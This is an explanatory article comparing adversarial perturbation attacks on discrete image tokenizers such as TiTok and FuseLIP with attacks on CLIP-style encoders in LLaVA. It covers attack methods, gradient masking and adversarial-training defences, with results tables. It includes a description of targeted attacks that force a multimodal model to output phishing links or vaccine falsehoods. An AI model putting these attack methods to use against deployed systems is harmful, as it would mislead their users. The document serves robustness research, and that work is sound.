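# Adversarial attacks on discrete image tokenizers, compared with attacks on CLIP-style encoders

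## How images become tokens, and what it means to attack them

A discrete image tokenizer is a neural network that turns a picture into a short sequence of entries from a finite list, much as a text tokenizer turns a sentence into entries from a vocabulary. Engineers built the first ones to compress and generate images. Multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, now also use them to encode input pictures, in place of CLIP-style encoders, whose output is continuous.

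An adversarial attack on either kind of network is a change to the image, small enough that a person hardly notices it, which an attacker computes to make the model's output wrong. Research on such attacks against CLIP-style encoders goes back at least to 2023. Research on attacks against tokenizers is newer, and Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, as the first systematic study. The two are worth comparing because a tokenizer has a rounding step that a CLIP-style encoder lacks, and rounding could plausibly help either the defender or the attacker. It can remove a small disturbance before it reaches the rest of the model, but it can also turn a tiny disturbance into a different symbol.

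### Two ways to encode a picture

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) consists of two networks with separate parameters, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space. It is trained on captioned images to place each image's vector close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. *FuseLIP* (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model can classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification: one writes a sentence for each class ("a photo of a dog"), encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The image network does no rounding between the pixels and the final vector. A small change to the pixels therefore moves the vector, by a little or a lot depending on how sensitive the network is to that change, and every later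 computation receives the moved vector.

The tokenizers in question use vector quantisation, a design that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, brought into deep generative models. An encoder first maps the image x to T vectors h_1, …, h_T, each a list of d numbers. These are the pre-quantisation embeddings, and up to this point the process resembles CLIP's. The tokenizer also stores a codebook, a learned list of K vectors e_1, …, e_K of the same length d. At each position i it looks up the entry nearest to the embedding:

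q_i = argmin over k in {1, …, K} of ‖h_i − e_k‖₂

The number q_i is the token index. Everything downstream uses this index or its codebook entry, not the embedding h_i. A second network, the detokenizer, can rebuild the image from the chosen entries.

Older tokenizers arrange their tokens in a grid, so that the top-left token describes the top-left patch of the image. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presented TiTok, a tokenizer without this grid. TiTok cuts a 256 × 256 image into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, appends a fixed number of extra vectors to the list of patches, and runs them all through a vision transformer. Only the outputs at the extra positions go on to the quantiser. A single token can thus carry information from anywhere in the image, and a change to any pixel can in principle change any token. To reconstruct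 the image, the detokenizer takes the quantised tokens plus one blank placeholder per patch and fills in the placeholders.

The TiTok versions that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked compress an image severely, into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Since 8,192 is 2 to the power 13, each token takes 13 bits and the whole image takes 128 × 13 = 1,664 bits, or 208 bytes. The raw image has 256 × 256 × 3 colour values of 8 bits each, about 945 times as much data. The main models in Yu and colleagues' paper have codebooks of 4,096 entries, so each token takes 12 bits and 128 tokens take 1,536 bits. The larger codebook also appears in a follow-up design, *Democratizing Text-to-Image Masked Generative Models with Compact Text-Aware One-Dimensional Tokens* (2025). The original tokenizer of van den Oord and colleagues compressed images far less, using 32 × 32 tokens of 9 bits for an image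 of 128 × 128 pixels, a reduction by a factor of about 43.

Two pictures with the same 128 indices give the rest of the model the same input. An attack that changes none of the indices therefore has no effect on a model that receives the picture only as tokens. No comparable guarantee exists for a continuous encoder.

The encoder, codebook and detokenizer are trained together. Van den Oord and colleagues use a training loss with three parts: the reconstruction error, a term that moves each codebook entry towards the embeddings assigned to it, and a "commitment" term that keeps embeddings close to their assigned entries. The commitment term matters for robustness because it affects how far a typical embedding is from its codebook entry.

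### What rounding does to a small shift

If embeddings have two coordinates and the codebook has two entries, (0, 0) and (1, 0), the nearest-neighbour rule splits the plane along the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0.5. Embeddings to the left of the line become (0, 0), and those to the right become (1, 0).

Suppose an attack moves an embedding from (0.48, 0) to (0.52, 0). The shift has length 0.04, but it crosses the line, so the token changes and the vector that the rest of the model receives moves by one unit, 25 times the original shift. A shift from (0.1, 0) to (0.4, 0) is more than seven times longer, but it doesn't cross the line, so the token and the vector stay the same. A vertical shift of any length, such as from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 3), also leaves the token unchanged.

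So quantisation erases some shifts and enlarges others, whereas a continuous encoder passes every shift on. What decides the outcome is the distance from the embedding to the nearest boundary. If e_a is the closest entry and e_b a rival, the distance to the boundary between them is

(‖h − e_b‖² − ‖h − e_a‖²) / (2 ‖e_b − e_a‖)

which gives 0.02 for the point (0.48, 0) and 0.4 for (0.1, 0). With a codebook of 8,192 entries there are 8,191 rivals, and the smallest of these distances is the embedding's safety margin: no shift shorter than that can change the token. The boundaries cut the space into cells, one per entry, and the tokenizer's output is constant inside each cell.

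Quantisation alone does not protect tokens from attack. An attacker changes pixels, and the encoder in front of the quantiser can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the embedding. A token is safe only if every embedding the attacker can reach lies within the same cell, which depends on the encoder at least as much as on the codebook. The attacker also chooses the direction of the change, so an embedding far from most of its cell's boundaries can still be vulnerable if it is close to one of them.

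A changed index does not always do harm. Two neighbouring codebook entries may stand for nearly the same visual content, and a model may still give the right answer after many of its tokens have changed. But swapping one entry for its neighbour can also do harm. FuseLIP learns its own vector for each token index instead of reusing the codebook's, so its design does not guarantee that entries close together in the codebook will stay close together in the model.

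### Where image tokens enter a larger model

A tokenizer does not answer questions by itself. The models that answer them fall into three families, which differ in where the image tokens enter the model.

FuseLIP is an encoder-only model that returns a single vector, as CLIP does, but its input can be an image, text or both. Schlarmann and colleagues add TiTok's token indices to an ordinary text vocabulary, so that a picture with a caption becomes one sequence of 128 image tokens followed by text tokens. One transformer with bidirectional attention processes the sequence, and its output at the end-of-text position is the vector for the whole input. TiTok stayed frozen during FuseLIP's training.

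In an encoder-decoder model such as 4M (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2023), an encoder processes the image tokens and a separate decoder generates output that may belong to another modality, such as a segmentation map. Schlarmann and colleagues note that 4M was trained on images both as tokens and as plain pixels. This matters to an attacker because an image supplied as pixels does not pass through the quantiser.

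UniTok-MLLM is a decoder-only model that Ma and colleagues (2025) built from the language model LLaMA-2-7B and their own tokenizer, UniTok. The language model takes the image tokens and the words of the prompt as input and writes its answer one token at a time. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the language model in autoregressive multimodal models has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer. This difference greatly affects how much computation each kind of attack needs.

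### The attacker's budget, access and goal

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x. The usual limit on δ is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The bound ε is the perturbation radius. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with a radius of 4/255, the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image can all change at once, each by at most 4 steps up or down. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124. Other norms describe other attackers. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) mentions ℓ0, which limits how many values change and suits an attacker who alters a few pixels drastically.

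A second assumption is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Without gradients, a black-box attacker must query the model, or build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box. White-box tests are harder on a defence because the attacker has full access to the model.

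An attacker can have an intermediate level of access, with full access to the tokenizer but none to the rest of the model. This is realistic because TiTok's code is public under an open licence, and a developer may build a closed product on a public tokenizer. This leads to the distinction between embedding attacks and end-to-end attacks. Both can be untargeted, where any wrong result will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular result.

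| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | maximise Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖² | minimise Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x′)‖², with x′ an image of the attacker's choice |
| End-to-end attack | maximise L(F(x + δ), y), with y the correct answer | minimise L(F(x + δ), y′), with y′ the answer the attacker wants |

Here F is the whole model and L is its task loss, such as the cross-entropy between predicted and correct class. The embedding attack needs only the tokenizer's encoder, not labels, the codebook or knowledge of the task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues considered attacking the token indices directly but decided against it because the indices are arbitrary numbers with little or no meaning of their own, and the resulting problem has no usable derivative. Instead, they push the embeddings far from their clean positions, expecting them to land in the wrong cells.

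An end-to-end attack optimizes the image directly to corrupt the model's final output, which makes it the stricter test of a defence. However, it requires computing gradients through the complete model, which takes a lot of compute when the language model has seven billion parameters.

Most experiments measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still gets right after an attack within the stated radius. Suppose a classifier gets 450 of 500 images right, and an attack at 4/255 finds a working perturbation for 270 of those. Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 180 out of 500, or 36%. The 36% is an upper bound, because a better attack might also succeed on some of the remaining 180 images. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack and the number of steps it ran.

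### Searching for the perturbation

The standard white-box method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation within the radius. At each step it computes the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the objective, and then clips back any value that has left the permitted range:

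δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

For a targeted attack, the sign flips. The untargeted embedding attack needs a random start because at δ = 0 the distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings and the gradient of that distance are both zero, so the search would never move.

The method is sensitive to the step size α, and a poor choice weakens the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. In 2020, Croce and Hein published Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with long steps and periodically checks whether the objective is still improving. If it is not, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of iterations. Bhagwatkar and colleagues use 10 during training, 100 in most of their tests, and 2,000 for individual targeted examples.

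AutoAttack, from the same 2020 paper, combines several attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. The standard version contains two forms of APGD, a separate attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and a random search that uses no gradients. The random search is a safeguard, because gradients can be uninformative even when harmful perturbations exist.

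Quantisation blocks the gradient that an end-to-end attacker needs. The quantiser's output is constant inside a cell, so its derivative there is zero, and at a boundary the output jumps and has no derivative. An attacker who applies the chain rule as written therefore gets a gradient of zero for every pixel. Training a tokenizer poses the same problem, which van den Oord and colleagues worked around with the straight-through estimator, a method attackers have since adopted. The forward pass quantises as normal, while the backward pass treats the quantiser as the identity function and copies the gradient unchanged from the chosen codebook entry to the embedding.

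In the two-entry codebook, suppose the embedding is (0.3, 0), so the token is (0, 0), and the task loss has gradient (2, 0) at that token. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding is zero, but the straight-through estimator gives (2, 0), so the attacker moves the embedding to the right, to 0.37, then 0.44, then 0.49. The loss doesn't change during these steps because the token is still (0, 0). One more step moves the embedding past 0.5, and the token flips to (1, 0). The loss may not be higher there, because the gradient only describes the slope at (0, 0), and the loss could rise and then fall over the full unit between the two tokens.

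*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) analyses when the straight-through gradient is accurate. It writes the codebook entry as the embedding plus an error. If the error is zero, the estimator is exact. Otherwise, provided the network after the quantiser is smooth, the gradient error is at most proportional to the distance between the embedding and the entry. When the gradient error is large, following the gradient is not guaranteed to improve the objective. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) reports that the estimates are biased but the method works in practice. That finding comes from training, where a biased gradient makes learning somewhat less efficient. In a robustness test, it can lead to the wrong conclusion, because an attack that fails through bad gradients gives the same results as one that fails because the model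 is robust. This problem is known as gradient masking. The embedding attack avoids it because its objective is computed before the quantiser and all of its derivatives are exact, although that objective is only a proxy for the damage.

### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues formulated in 2018 as one optimisation problem inside another:

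min over θ of (1/|D|) Σ_(x, y)∈D [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training image x with label y, it finds the perturbation within the radius that most increases the loss of the current model f_θ. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters θ, but on the attacked images. In practice, a few steps of gradient ascent approximately solve the inner problem, and the search starts again at every update because the model has changed. With ten attack steps, each update needs roughly ten additional forward and backward passes through the network. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, which avoids training it again from scratch.

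Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the drop tends to grow with the training radius. It also doesn't prove that the model is robust. It counters the perturbations that the inner search found, and only a stronger attack can reveal whether others remain.

For tokenizers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues replace the task loss with the embedding distance, so the training needs no labels. The encoder is trained to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one, while the codebook and everything after it stay fixed. They took this approach from FARE, a method for hardening CLIP encoders. They point out that the quantiser in principle makes the task easier, because the new embedding only has to fall in the same cell as the old one, not match it exactly. A CLIP encoder has no quantiser, so any error that remains in its output after training reaches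 the rest of the model.

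## CLIP encoders: the attack on continuous features and the training that resists it

LLaVA, an openly available multimodal model used in many robustness studies, encodes images with CLIP and has no quantiser between the pixels and the language model. The encoder is usually ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with roughly 300 million parameters. At a resolution of 224 × 224, it divides an image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and outputs one vector per patch, plus a summary vector. Researchers call these the patch tokens and the class token, although they are all continuous vectors and don't come from a codebook. Zero-shot classification compares the class token with the text vectors, while LLaVA's language model mainly uses the patch tokens.

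### Pushing the features away from their clean values

An embedding attack on this encoder runs projected gradient ascent on the distance between the features of the perturbed image, φ(x + δ), and those of the clean one, φ(x). For the squared distance the gradient is

∇_δ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = 2 J(x + δ)ᵀ (φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A vision transformer consists of matrix multiplications, softmaxes and smooth activation functions, all of which have usable derivatives. The gradient therefore reaches the pixels without a substitute such as the straight-through estimator.

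Small changes have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose one feature were a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image, with weights of equal size w and varying sign. Random changes of ±ε would mostly cancel and shift the feature by about 388εw, since 388 is the square root of 150,528. Changes that match the signs of the weights add up and shift it 388 times as far. A real encoder isn't linear, but the gradient gives the attacker the same kind of information about signs at every step of the attack.

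In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an attack of this kind against the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, with 100 steps on 500 images per dataset. They minimised the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed patch tokens. One test was captioning everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, scored with CIDEr, which measures how much wording a caption shares with human-written ones. Good models score above 100. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 to 10.8 at a radius of 2/255 and to 7.1 at 4/255.

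The attack's effect depends heavily on which features it targets. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the class token, the COCO score at 4/255 was still 25.5. They derive a bound that helps explain this result. A shift in the class token carries over to the patch tokens at no more than about 3/√n of its size, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is about 19%. An earlier attack, *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), also sums its loss over all the visual tokens.

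The strength of the attack also depends on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the attack on the patch tokens left a score of 39.6. Mei and colleagues conjecture that Euclidean distance concentrates the shift in a few dimensions, to which the next layer may be insensitive. Whatever the reason, anyone testing a defence should be aware that an embedding attack can have a mild effect because its objective was poorly chosen.

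### How the damage reaches the language model

LLaVA passes each patch token through a small projection network, which turns it into a vector of the kind that the language model uses for words. If the projection is a matrix W, a shift Δz in the patch tokens becomes a shift ΔzW in the language model's input, and Mei and colleagues prove that

‖Δz W‖_F ≥ σ_min(W) ‖Δz‖_F

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value, is the smallest factor by which W scales any direction. If σ_min(W) is 0.5, a shift of length 10 is still at least 5 long after the projection. As long as σ_min(W) is above zero, the projection cannot remove the shift entirely, whereas a quantiser removes any shift that stays inside a cell. The proof covers a linear projection, as in the first LLaVA, but LLaVA-1.5 uses a small nonlinear network instead. The proof also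 shows only that the language model's input changes, which doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

In captioning, the embedding attack was stronger and faster than a single end-to-end attack. It reduced LLaVA's COCO score to 7.1 in 8.5 hours, while APGD through the whole of LLaVA reduced it to 13.1 and would have taken about 25.5 hours on the full dataset. An ensemble of end-to-end attacks reduced the score to 3.1 but needed about 42 hours.

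Question answering held up better against the embedding attack. At 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.4% on VQAv2, which asks questions about photographs, and from 37.1% to 10.1% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in the image. The end-to-end ensemble reduced TextVQA accuracy to zero. Mei and colleagues found that the average attention score from LLaVA's output to the words of the prompt was higher in question answering (0.47) than in captioning (0.35). A model that can no longer use the image can still guess from the question, and the embedding attack, unlike an end-to-end one, does not steer that guess.

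### The same weakness in other encoders

Encoders trained without captions are vulnerable too, so CLIP's training on captions is not the cause. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of widely used encoders, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They trained separate output layers for classification and segmentation on top of a small DINOv2 model, then attacked only the encoder's patch tokens. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the segmentation score fell from 81.4 to 11.6. The same classifier had kept 95.8% accuracy under heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% under blurring, so tolerance of ordinary image damage is a poor predictor of tolerance of attacks.

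The strength of these attacks is hard to express as a perturbation radius, because Pulfer and colleagues capped each pixel change at 8/255 but matched the attacks by a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 steps out of 255. At that strength, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, fell from 56% to 0.03%. They also attacked SigLIP, a CLIP-style encoder, inside the multimodal model PaliGemma. PaliGemma's COCO score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. On VQAv2, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with more varied answers. The smaller drop on yes/no questions would be expected if the model was partly guessing.

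Attacked images transferred poorly and inconsistently between different encoders, but they often worked on fine-tuned copies of the same encoder. Images made against the public DINOv2 reduced accuracy to 10.4% on a copy fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights), while a copy whose weights had all been retrained kept 92.4% accuracy. A company that builds a closed product on a public encoder is therefore exposed to these attacks if it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged or changes them only slightly.

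### Three training objectives

Mao and colleagues published the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP's image encoder in 2023. They called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset. For an attacked image z whose correct class is y, the loss is

L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

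where ψ(t_k) is the text vector for "a photo of" class k. TeCoA uses this as the task loss in ordinary adversarial training.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that it has two problems. First, the loss uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the encoder's features for other concepts. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so training could double the length of some image vectors and halve others without changing the loss. LLaVA uses the vectors without normalizing their length, so it would then receive input unlike anything it was trained on.

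Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new encoder φ to solve

min over φ of Σ_i [ max over ‖z − x_i‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x_i)‖² ]

Bhagwatkar and colleagues later adapted this objective to tokenizers. Because the clean image is one of the permitted values of z, a low loss also means that the encoder has kept its old output on clean images. A developer can then swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

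Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that zero-shot classification still works if fine-tuning keeps the features close to the original ones. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖ / ‖φ_Org(x)‖. If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per update, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss on the class token alone, because including the patch tokens used more memory and brought no improvement in early experiments. That is surprising, given that LLaVA relies on patch tokens and that attacks on the class token are weaker. Still, the protection carries over to the patch tokens. When Mei and colleagues attacked them at 8/255, twice FARE's training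 radius, LLaVA scored 48.6 on COCO with the FARE encoder and 3.7 with the original.

FARE stays closer than TeCoA to the original CLIP's features. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embedding by a mean squared distance of 903.8. The FARE encoder's output was 47.6 from the original embedding on clean images and 81.9 under attack. For TeCoA the distances were 292.7 and 335.0, so most of its departure from CLIP was present before any attack. The comparison favours FARE because FARE is trained to minimise this distance, but it explains why TeCoA fits less well into a model built around CLIP.

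Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, criticise FARE's squared distance. They argue that distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly uniform and that the loss favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. The point about pixels is weak, because FARE compares embeddings and never compares pixels. Their own method passes the clean and the attacked image through the same encoder, giving r_c and r_a, and minimises

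L = −½ [ cos(r_a, sg(r_c)) + cos(r_c, sg(r_a)) ]

where sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the vector as a constant. Without some such safeguard, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector.

For vectors of length one, squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the two objectives are more similar than the criticism suggests. Sim-CLIP differs mainly in ignoring vector length, which was one of the objections to TeCoA, and in dropping the frozen original encoder as a reference. Both changes mean the encoder's features can drift further from those LLaVA was trained on.

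### What the hardened encoders achieved in 2024

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the original CLIP with TeCoA and FARE. They retrained TeCoA themselves because Mao and colleagues had not trained a ViT-L/14. To check their training recipe, they also trained a smaller TeCoA model, which beat the published one on ImageNet by a wide margin, so the baseline was not weak. The number in each model name below is the training radius, so FARE-4 is an encoder fine-tuned with FARE at 4/255.

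All the encoders are ViT-L/14, and all fine-tuning used 224 × 224 images. The ImageNet attack ran two versions of APGD for 100 iterations each on 1,000 images at the same resolution. The VQAv2 and COCO attacks ran end to end through LLaVA-1.5 7B on 500 images per dataset. Each cell gives the clean score, then the scores under attack at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy (%) | LLaVA on VQAv2, accuracy (%) | LLaVA on COCO, CIDEr |
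|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 |

TeCoA leads on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet labels, and TeCoA-2 even beats the original CLIP on clean images there. Averaged over 13 other classification datasets, FARE-4 scores 61.1% on clean images and 32.4% under attack at 4/255, against 54.2% and 31.9% for TeCoA-4. FARE-4 has the highest captioning scores under attack, but it still loses 60% of its captioning score at the radius it was trained for. On VQAv2, FARE-4 is five points better than TeCoA-4 on clean images, while the 1.2-point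 gap between them at 4/255 is within sampling error for 500 images.

The end-to-end attack in these tests was unusually thorough. For each COCO image, it ran APGD for 100 iterations against each of the five human captions, dropped images whose score had already collapsed, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. For questions, it also tried to force particular wrong answers, such as "Maybe". On 200 COCO images, the multimodal model OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scored 55.6 at 4/255 under an older single attack and 21.7 under this one. In the VQAv2 row for the original CLIP, this attack reduces accuracy to zero, while the embedding attack of Mei and colleagues left 38.4% on the same model at the same radius. An embedding-attack result for a tokenizer therefore can't be fairly compared with the end-to-end figures in the table.

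Differences in testing probably also explain Sim-CLIP's reported lead. With LLaVA at 4/255, Hossain and Imteaj report COCO scores of 90.3 for Sim-CLIP-4 and 83.5 for FARE-4, but the table gives FARE-4 only 40.9. Their clean score for FARE-4 is also higher, 119.4 against 102.4, so the two set-ups must differ in more than the attack.

Targeted attacks, which try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, are harder, and the hardened encoders resisted them much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts, including a phishing link and a false claim about vaccines, on 25 images each. With 10,000 iterations at 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the original CLIP, 2% of the time on FARE-2, and never on FARE-4. At 2/255, the attack on the original CLIP also succeeded every time with 10,000 iterations, but only 59% of the time with 500.

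Hardened encoders also help attackers produce images that work against other models. Mei and colleagues made adversarial images at 16/255 and tested them on MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder. Images made against the original CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's COCO score from 96.7 to 55.2, and images made against FARE-4 lowered it to 8.9. They argue that because FARE resists superficial perturbations, the attack has to find changes that disrupt the picture's meaning, and that other encoders are sensitive to those changes too.

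### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

The 2024 scores are no longer the best available. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that FARE and similar methods are limited because they keep the new encoder's features close to CLIP's original ones. They trained LLaVA to use encoders that Wang and colleagues had trained adversarially on web-scale collections of captioned images, without requiring those encoders to match the original CLIP. For comparison, they retrained FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 at 336 × 336.

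The figures below are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack is a strong end-to-end ensemble at 8/255, so the numbers don't match those in the 2024 table.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean / attacked (CIDEr) | Question answering, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5 / 0.0 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4 / 13.1 |
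| FARE-4 | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| Classifier hardened on ImageNet only (ViT-B/16) | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| Web-scale adversarial pretraining (ViT-L/14) | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

The encoder pretrained on web-scale data scores about 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points higher than FARE-4 under attack, and it also does better on clean images. It is the same size as FARE's encoder, so network size can't explain the gains.

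It is much less certain that CLIP's feature space was the obstacle. The argument has some merit, because FARE trains its encoder to match the output of a network that was never robust, and a robust encoder may need to ignore details that the original features depend on. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO, a 2025 method that trains the encoder to prefer correct answers on clean images and reject wrong ones on attacked images. It improved on FARE-4 but was similarly limited under the ensemble attack.

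But besides being free of CLIP's image features, the new encoders were trained on attacked images at web scale, while FARE made two passes through ImageNet. They also weren't entirely independent of CLIP, since Malik and colleagues note that their pretraining used a frozen CLIP text encoder. The ViT-B/16 classifier, which had no tie to CLIP, did worse than FARE-4, although it is a smaller network and wasn't trained on captions. Isolating the supposed ceiling would require running FARE's objective on web-scale data, or fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet without FARE's constraint and then retraining LLaVA around it. A shortage of adversarial training data explains the results so far at least as well as a ceiling does.

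FARE can be used in an existing model as is, while the new encoders require LLaVA's projection and language model to be retrained. Malik and colleagues also tested a simpler defense for the unhardened CLIP, adding random noise to each image before the model processes it. This raised scores under attack to levels comparable with the hardened models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but they acknowledge that it doesn't hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

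Training the language model on attacked images does not make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially with the original CLIP encoder, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the ensemble attack were zero. With the robust encoder, the same training helped as long as the encoder stayed frozen. Updating the encoder during this training cut the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

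## TiTok in the FuseLIP embedding models

Of the models that take images as tokens, FuseLIP is the most like CLIP. It classifies images and finds matching ones as CLIP does, by comparing the cosine similarity of vectors. But FuseLIP receives an image only as 128 token indices, so an attack has to change the indices that the quantizer outputs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked FuseLIP with and without labels, then hardened its tokenizer, TiTok, and attacked FuseLIP again.

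### What the two networks learned

Schlarmann and colleagues built FuseLIP in two sizes. FuseLIP-S joins the tokenizer TiTok-S-128 (25.9 million parameters) to a transformer with 42.1 million parameters. FuseLIP-B joins TiTok-BL-128 (86.6 million) to a transformer with 65.6 million. Each codebook entry is a list of 64 numbers.

The tokenizer and the transformer were trained on different data. TiTok learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures, without captions or class labels. In the two-stage recipe of Yu and colleagues, it first learns to reproduce the codes that an older tokenizer assigns to the same picture, and then only the detokenizer is trained further, on pixels. Neither stage directly trains TiTok to give similar tokens to two photographs of dogs.

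The transformer learned what the tokens mean from captioned images and from pairs such as an image with an instruction ("flip horizontally") and the resulting image. Its main loss runs over all combinations in a batch B:

L = (1/|B|) Σ_r Σ_s log(1 + exp(z_rs · (b − t · f(u_r)·f(v_s))))

Here f(u_r) and f(v_s) are FuseLIP's output vectors, scaled to length one, and t and b are learned numbers. The factor z_rs is 1 if the two inputs belong together and −1 otherwise, so the loss falls as matching inputs become more similar and mismatched ones less similar. A second loss, with a weight of 0.25, trains the model to predict a random 10% of the tokens, which are hidden from it. FuseLIP is therefore trained on inputs with missing tokens, but not on inputs with wrong ones.

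Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested classification on Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes) and Caltech101 (about a hundred kinds of object). These easy tests make sense because FuseLIP-B reaches only 32.7% accuracy on the full ImageNet, while the much more heavily trained CLIP ViT-L/14 reaches 74.9%.

The other two tests are retrieval tasks that Schlarmann and colleagues designed. In OI-Crop, the query is a photograph plus the name of an object in it, and the model must pick the matching crop from ten candidates. Four of the wrong candidates show other objects from the same photograph, and five show the same kind of object from other photographs. In OI-Pos, the photograph contains exactly two objects of the same kind, and the query specifies the left or the right one. The candidates are crops of the two objects and usually two crops from the edge of the photograph. Random guessing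 scores 10.0% on OI-Crop and 26.6% on OI-Pos.

### Pushing the embeddings instead of the indices

The embedding attack on TiTok runs APGD for 100 steps to maximise Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖², the total squared shift of the 128 pre-quantisation embeddings. An attacker can use the same perturbation against any model built on TiTok.

The token indices are arbitrary numbers, so an attacker targeting them directly could at best try to change as many as possible. The number of changed tokens has no usable gradient and cannot exceed 128. Once all 128 have changed, the count is the same whether the changes are harmless or severely damaging.

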